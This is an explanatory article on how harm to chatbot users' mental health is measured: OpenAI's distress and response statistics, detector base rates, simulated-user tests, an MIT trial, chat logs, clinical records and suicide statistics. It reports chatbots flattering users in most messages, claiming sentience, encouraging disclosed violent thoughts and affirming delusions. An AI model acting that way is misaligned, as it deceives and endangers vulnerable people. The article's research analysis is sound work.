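
OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. Some wrote ideal replies to difficult messages, some rated models' replies, and some advised on the general approach. OpenAI wrote guides describing the warning signs in a conversation and the replies it wants, and outside experts reviewed its definitions.

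The guides cover psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance. Reliance is probably the hardest to define, because many people enjoy talking to a chatbot without coming to harm. OpenAI looks for signs of exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
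|---|---|---|---|
| Users with possible signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages with possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Desired responses in automated tests, August 2025 model | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Desired responses in automated tests, October 2025 model | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fall in undesired responses in real traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired responses as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |

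The first row counts people who show signs of distress, whatever the cause, including people who were suicidal before they opened ChatGPT and people whom the conversation helped. For suicide, it covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the row for messages also covers implicit signs. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) equates the 0.15% for suicide to 1.2 million users a week. Some users appear in more than one category, so the three shares can't be added together.

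The automated tests use conversations that OpenAI chose because its existing models handled them badly. The 27% therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandled 73% of ordinary conversations with psychotic users. The selection also exaggerates progress, because the older models failed some of these conversations by chance and would have handled them properly on a second attempt.

The size of the improvement also depends on the test. On suicide and self-harm, undesired responses fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of 61%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares how well the same two models avoid forbidden content. In that comparison, failures fell by 47% in conversations about the intention to self-harm and by 44% in conversations about self-harm instructions.

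OpenAI published the reductions in undesired responses for real traffic, but not the rates before and after. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

Clinicians who rated the same responses reached the same conclusion 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If each clinician called half of the responses desirable at random, two of them would agree 50% of the time. The usual correction is

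corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Corrected for chance agreement of 50%, OpenAI's range becomes 0.42 to 0.54. The range would be lower still if most responses were desirable, because chance agreement would then be higher. So whether a response counts as undesired depends partly on which clinician rates it.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to later ones. Safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% in tests that spread the signs over several conversations, and by 50% in long single conversations. OpenAI gave neither the underlying scores nor a new estimate of how many users are in distress.

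In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported further gains on difficult self-harm conversations. It also warned that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable, because the policies, graders and test conversations keep changing.

### Why rare distress is hard to count

Suppose a detector catches 90% of the users who show signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. If 0.15% of users are affected, the detector would give these results for a million users:

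| | Affected | Not affected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 999 | 2,349 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 997,501 | 997,651 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The detector flags about 0.23% of users, although only 0.15% are affected, and roughly four in ten flags are wrong. If its false positive rate were 0.2%, it would flag 0.33% of users, and six in ten flags would be wrong. An update to the detector could therefore look like a change in users' mental health.

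If OpenAI's 0.15% were the raw output of this imaginary detector, correcting it for the detector's errors would give a much smaller share:

(0.0015 − 0.001) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.00056, or about 0.06%

OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease, but it didn't publish its detector's error rates or say whether it had corrected for them. If its 0.07% figure for psychosis and mania is uncorrected, the detector's false positive rate can't be much above 0.07%, because a higher rate would produce more false alarms than the total number of cases flagged.

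That standard is hard to meet, especially for a detector that checks messages one at a time. If it wrongly flags one message in 100,000, then each week it will wrongly flag about 0.1% of people who send 100 messages. Detectors also miss people who never mention their distress, so the published shares are best treated as rough estimates.

### Simulated users

Researchers who can't see OpenAI's traffic can have one language model play a distressed user and another judge the chatbot's replies. Belli and colleagues, most of whom work for the mental health company Spring Health, built VERA-MH this way to test how chatbots respond to suicidal users. Of its 100 invented users, 30 each are at high, medium and low risk of suicide, and ten are at no risk. The researchers recommend two conversations of up to 30 turns with each user. The judge then answers up to 35 narrow questions about each conversation,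 such as whether the chatbot failed to do something important.

Belli and colleagues report a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 between clinicians who used these questions, and at least 0.77 between clinicians and the judge. The first figure is much better than the 77% at the top of OpenAI's range, which includes agreement by chance. The narrow questions probably helped the clinicians agree.

In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) simulated a wider range of distress. They combined five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis and depression, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or permission to do something risky. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times on nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. The judge gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest average score for concerning behaviour and Grok 4 the highest. Newer models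 did better than older ones, except for Grok.

Concerning behaviour also tended to increase as conversations went on. A simulated user might say that the neighbours were watching them, and the chatbot might sympathise and then accept further details as the user added them. But the model playing the user was meant to expose failures, so it may have pushed harder in later turns. Real users might push less, or they might keep talking to a chatbot for months, whereas the simulated conversations lasted at most ten turns.

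A simpler method is to send the chatbot scripted messages. According to The Washington Times (2026), psychiatrists compared how ChatGPT responded to 79 statements that someone with psychosis might make and to 79 statements from people without it. All the versions they tested had high rates of inappropriate responses, and the free version was the most likely to affirm unstable thinking. Scripts make it easy to compare versions, but they can't measure what happens after the first reply.

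Simulated users don't have a mental state that can get worse, so all these tests measure the chatbot's conduct. They can also miss parts of the product. VERA-MH covers only the chatbot's text, not pop-up messages or any system for alerting a person. It also evaluates each conversation separately, so it would miss dependence that grows over many conversations.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured users rather than the chatbot's replies. The team, from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Questionnaires measured loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4), emotional dependence on the chatbot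 (from 1 to 5), compulsive use and how much people socialised.

Participants were slightly less lonely after the four weeks, but they also socialised slightly less. Every participant used a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or people who were getting lonelier may have talked more. In *Chatbot Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that usage didn't directly predict loneliness. Both findings could be right, because most of the trial's participants had never used a companion chatbot.

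The random assignment allows firmer conclusions about voice and text. After adjusting for time spent talking, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. The largest difference in dependence was about 0.1 points on the five-point scale. However, the assigned version also affected how long people talked, which was 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. Adjusting for time may therefore have reintroduced a bias that the random assignment had removed.

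With 981 participants, the trial was too small to measure the rarer harms. If the participants resembled ChatGPT's users in general, only one or two would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. The average dependence score was also close to the bottom of the scale. The trial provides fairly good evidence about small effects on ordinary adults but almost none about people in crisis.

### Chat logs, clinical records and lawsuits

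Other researchers start with people who have already come to harm. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people who had reported psychological harm or whose relatives had reported it. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels agreed with the researchers' labels almost as well as the researchers' labels agreed with one another (0.57 compared with 0.61, corrected for chance).

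Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

These logs show in detail what a chatbot said to someone who became delusional. But Moore and colleagues excluded logs with no sign of delusion, so they can't estimate how often chatbot use leads to delusion. They also had no logs from unharmed users for comparison. If chatbots flatter everyone in 80% of their messages, flattery alone can't explain why these 19 people became delusional and others didn't.

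Danish researchers searched the clinical notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have had negative consequences for 38 of the patients, most commonly involving delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Staff hadn't asked patients about chatbots systematically, so the true number is probably higher. Mentions of chatbots increased over time, but one of the researchers, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, says in NR Times's *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* that growing awareness among staff probably explains part of the rise.

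*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* searched records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. The researchers judged that 28 of them had "AI psychosis". Of those 28, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, and in 18 the chatbot had mainly amplified an existing problem. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no recorded conversations with it, so counting notes that mention AI would have overstated the harm.

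Most of the "AI psychosis" cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers call that model more sycophantic. But the timing is weak evidence of a link, because more than half of the study period fell after the release and ChatGPT was gaining users.

Even a careful case history may not reveal the cause. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors rather than the main one. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" isn't an established diagnosis and that such reports can't show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

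Records also miss people who confide only in a chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts the death of a 29-year-old woman who had told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but had not told her therapist, her parents or her best friend. A search of her therapist's notes would have found no mention of these thoughts.

Lawsuits can reveal such private conversations. According to Moore and colleagues, two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging harms that included addiction, delusions and suicide. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that a court had combined multiple such cases into one proceeding in California, and that lawyers planned to file more. A court may examine a person's chats and medical history more closely than any researcher could. But allegations aren't findings, and the number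 of lawsuits depends on publicity and on whether families find a lawyer.

### National suicide statistics

Official statistics include deaths that never led to a lawsuit. Belli and colleagues cite more than 48,000 suicides in the United States in 2024, 2.2 million attempts there, and about 746,000 suicides worldwide in 2021. These figures measure the harm much more directly than a score for chatbot replies does, but they don't show who used a chatbot or what it said.

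A real effect could also be too small to detect in the national suicide total. Suppose chatbots caused 100 extra suicides a year in the United States. That would raise the yearly total of about 48,000 by only 0.2%. Even if deaths occurred independently at a constant rate, the total would typically vary by about 220, the square root of 48,000. Changes in the economy or in access to treatment could move it much further. Chatbots might also prevent some suicides, and the total would reflect only the difference.

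National figures are still useful as a baseline. If ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users had the same suicide rate as the world in 2021, about 1,600 of them would die by suicide each week even if the chatbot had no effect. Some of those people would have discussed their distress with ChatGPT. A death that follows such a conversation is a reason to investigate, but the timing alone doesn't show that the chatbot contributed.

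### Do the measures agree?

| Measure | What researchers observe | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Company traffic | Signs of distress and replies in real use | What happened to the user; distress that the detector overlooks |
| Simulated or scripted users | Replies to the same situations from many models | Any effect on a person |
| Trial with questionnaires | Changes in loneliness and dependence | Rare crises; effects that take longer than four weeks |
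| Chat logs from harmed users | The course of a conversation that went badly | How common such cases are; similar users who stayed well |
| Clinical records | Symptoms, diagnosis and treatment | People outside treatment; most of the conversation |
| Lawsuits | One case in great detail | Cases that nobody brings to court |
| National statistics | Recorded deaths and estimated attempts | Who used a chatbot, and how |

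The 38 Danish patients are about 0.07% of those whose notes the researchers searched. OpenAI's estimate of the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania is also 0.07%, but the match is a coincidence. The Danish figure is the share of psychiatric patients with a recorded harm over nearly three years, while OpenAI's is the share of all users with possible symptoms in one week.

The measures agree more about which replies have improved. Newer models, apart from Grok, did better in OpenAI's automated tests, its clinicians' assessments and the simulations by Weilnhammer and colleagues. But OpenAI's clinicians saw the largest gain on suicide and self-harm, where its automated tests showed the smallest. This may be partly because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with an August version of GPT-5.

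Some of the studies also link long or heavy use to more trouble. Simulated conversations became more concerning over time, the trial's heavier users ended up lonelier, and in the chat logs, declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. Each result has a different weakness, so together they are stronger evidence than any one of them. But the survey of companion users found no direct link between use and loneliness, and only the simulations rule out that distress led people to talk more.

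Researchers don't fully agree on what a good reply is, either. A chatbot earns credit on VERA-MH for being supportive and "appropriately validating". Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that validation can strengthen a delusion, and that reducing one kind of risk can increase another. For example, sympathy for someone who feels watched is kind, but it may also reinforce their belief that they are being watched. A chatbot could improve on one test and get worse on another because the tests reward different behaviour.

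### Why better replies may not mean fewer people harmed

A rate of desired responses belongs to the first of the three layers between an output and a harm, and the trial suggests that it may not track the harm closely. The text chatbot gave empathetic replies in 47% of its messages, compared with 43% for the expressive voice version and 29% for the neutral one. It also reminded people most often of the value of human connections. Ranking the versions by their replies would therefore have put text first, yet its users ended up lonelier and more dependent than the voice users, with time held equal. The comparison of replies was exploratory, and text differs from speech in many other ways, so the empathy may not have caused the dependence.

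Harm can build up without a single bad reply, as in some of the incidents involving children. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* gives lost sleep and withdrawal from other people as examples. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 distressed users get worse because of a chatbot, 500 of them after a bad reply and 1,500 after months of acceptable ones. If the developer prevents 65% of the bad replies and 65% of the harm they cause, 325 fewer people get worse, a drop of only 16%.

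Good replies may have less effect than that if people ignore a helpline number, rephrase the question or switch to another chatbot. They could also have more effect if they reach people nobody else would have reached and persuade them to get help. Response rates don't show which of these happens.

A randomised comparison could show whether a safeguard reduces harm to distressed users. A developer introducing a new safeguard in stages could randomly choose which consenting users get it first, then ask both groups a month later about their symptoms and any emergency treatment. Suppose 1% of distressed users without the safeguard need emergency care in that month. Researchers would need about 35,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.8% at the usual significance level.

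If the developer used the imaginary detector to find participants, four in ten wouldn't be in crisis and would have little to gain from the safeguard. That would dilute the measured effect, so each group would need about 61,000 people. OpenAI has enough users for such a trial. It would be harder to get consent from people in crisis and to keep in touch with them, and those who stop answering may be the ones who got worse.

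UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford that will compare patients' chat logs with their mental health history and treatment. This could show whether symptoms began before or after heavy chatbot use. To estimate the chatbot's effect, the researchers would also need a comparison, such as similar patients who don't use chatbots, or the same patients in weeks when they use them less.

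### Limits on collecting outcomes

Linking OpenAI's chat logs to hospital records would make the harm easier to measure, because OpenAI usually doesn't learn what happened to its users and hospitals rarely have their patients' conversations. But it would also put some of the most private things people write alongside their medical records.

Researchers can ask users for permission to analyze their data. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) explains that an ethics board approved the trial with MIT and that participants explicitly consented to the analysis of their individual data. But people who agree to such a study may differ from those who don't, and someone in the middle of a psychotic episode may be unable to give informed consent.

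Withholding a safeguard from suicidal people would also be hard to justify if researchers already had good reason to think it worked. A staged release is easier to defend when the developer can't give the safeguard to everyone at once, or when nobody knows which of two versions is better. Researchers would still need a plan for anyone who reported being in danger.

Protecting privacy can make the data less useful. A support group removed identifying details from some of the logs that Moore and colleagues analysed, so the researchers did not know those users' ages or genders. The Danish researchers withheld exact counts for any category with fewer than five patients, because readers might have recognised the patients.

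Following up with everyone a detector flags would also be intrusive. With 900 million weekly users, the imaginary detector would wrongly flag about 900,000 people a week. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. It later announced a feature that lets adults choose a trusted person for ChatGPT to notify if the user may need support. That gives users more control, but some people confide in a chatbot because nobody else will find out. If they expect it to contact someone, they may stop mentioning suicide, and the measured rate of suicidal conversations would fall even though just as many people were in danger.
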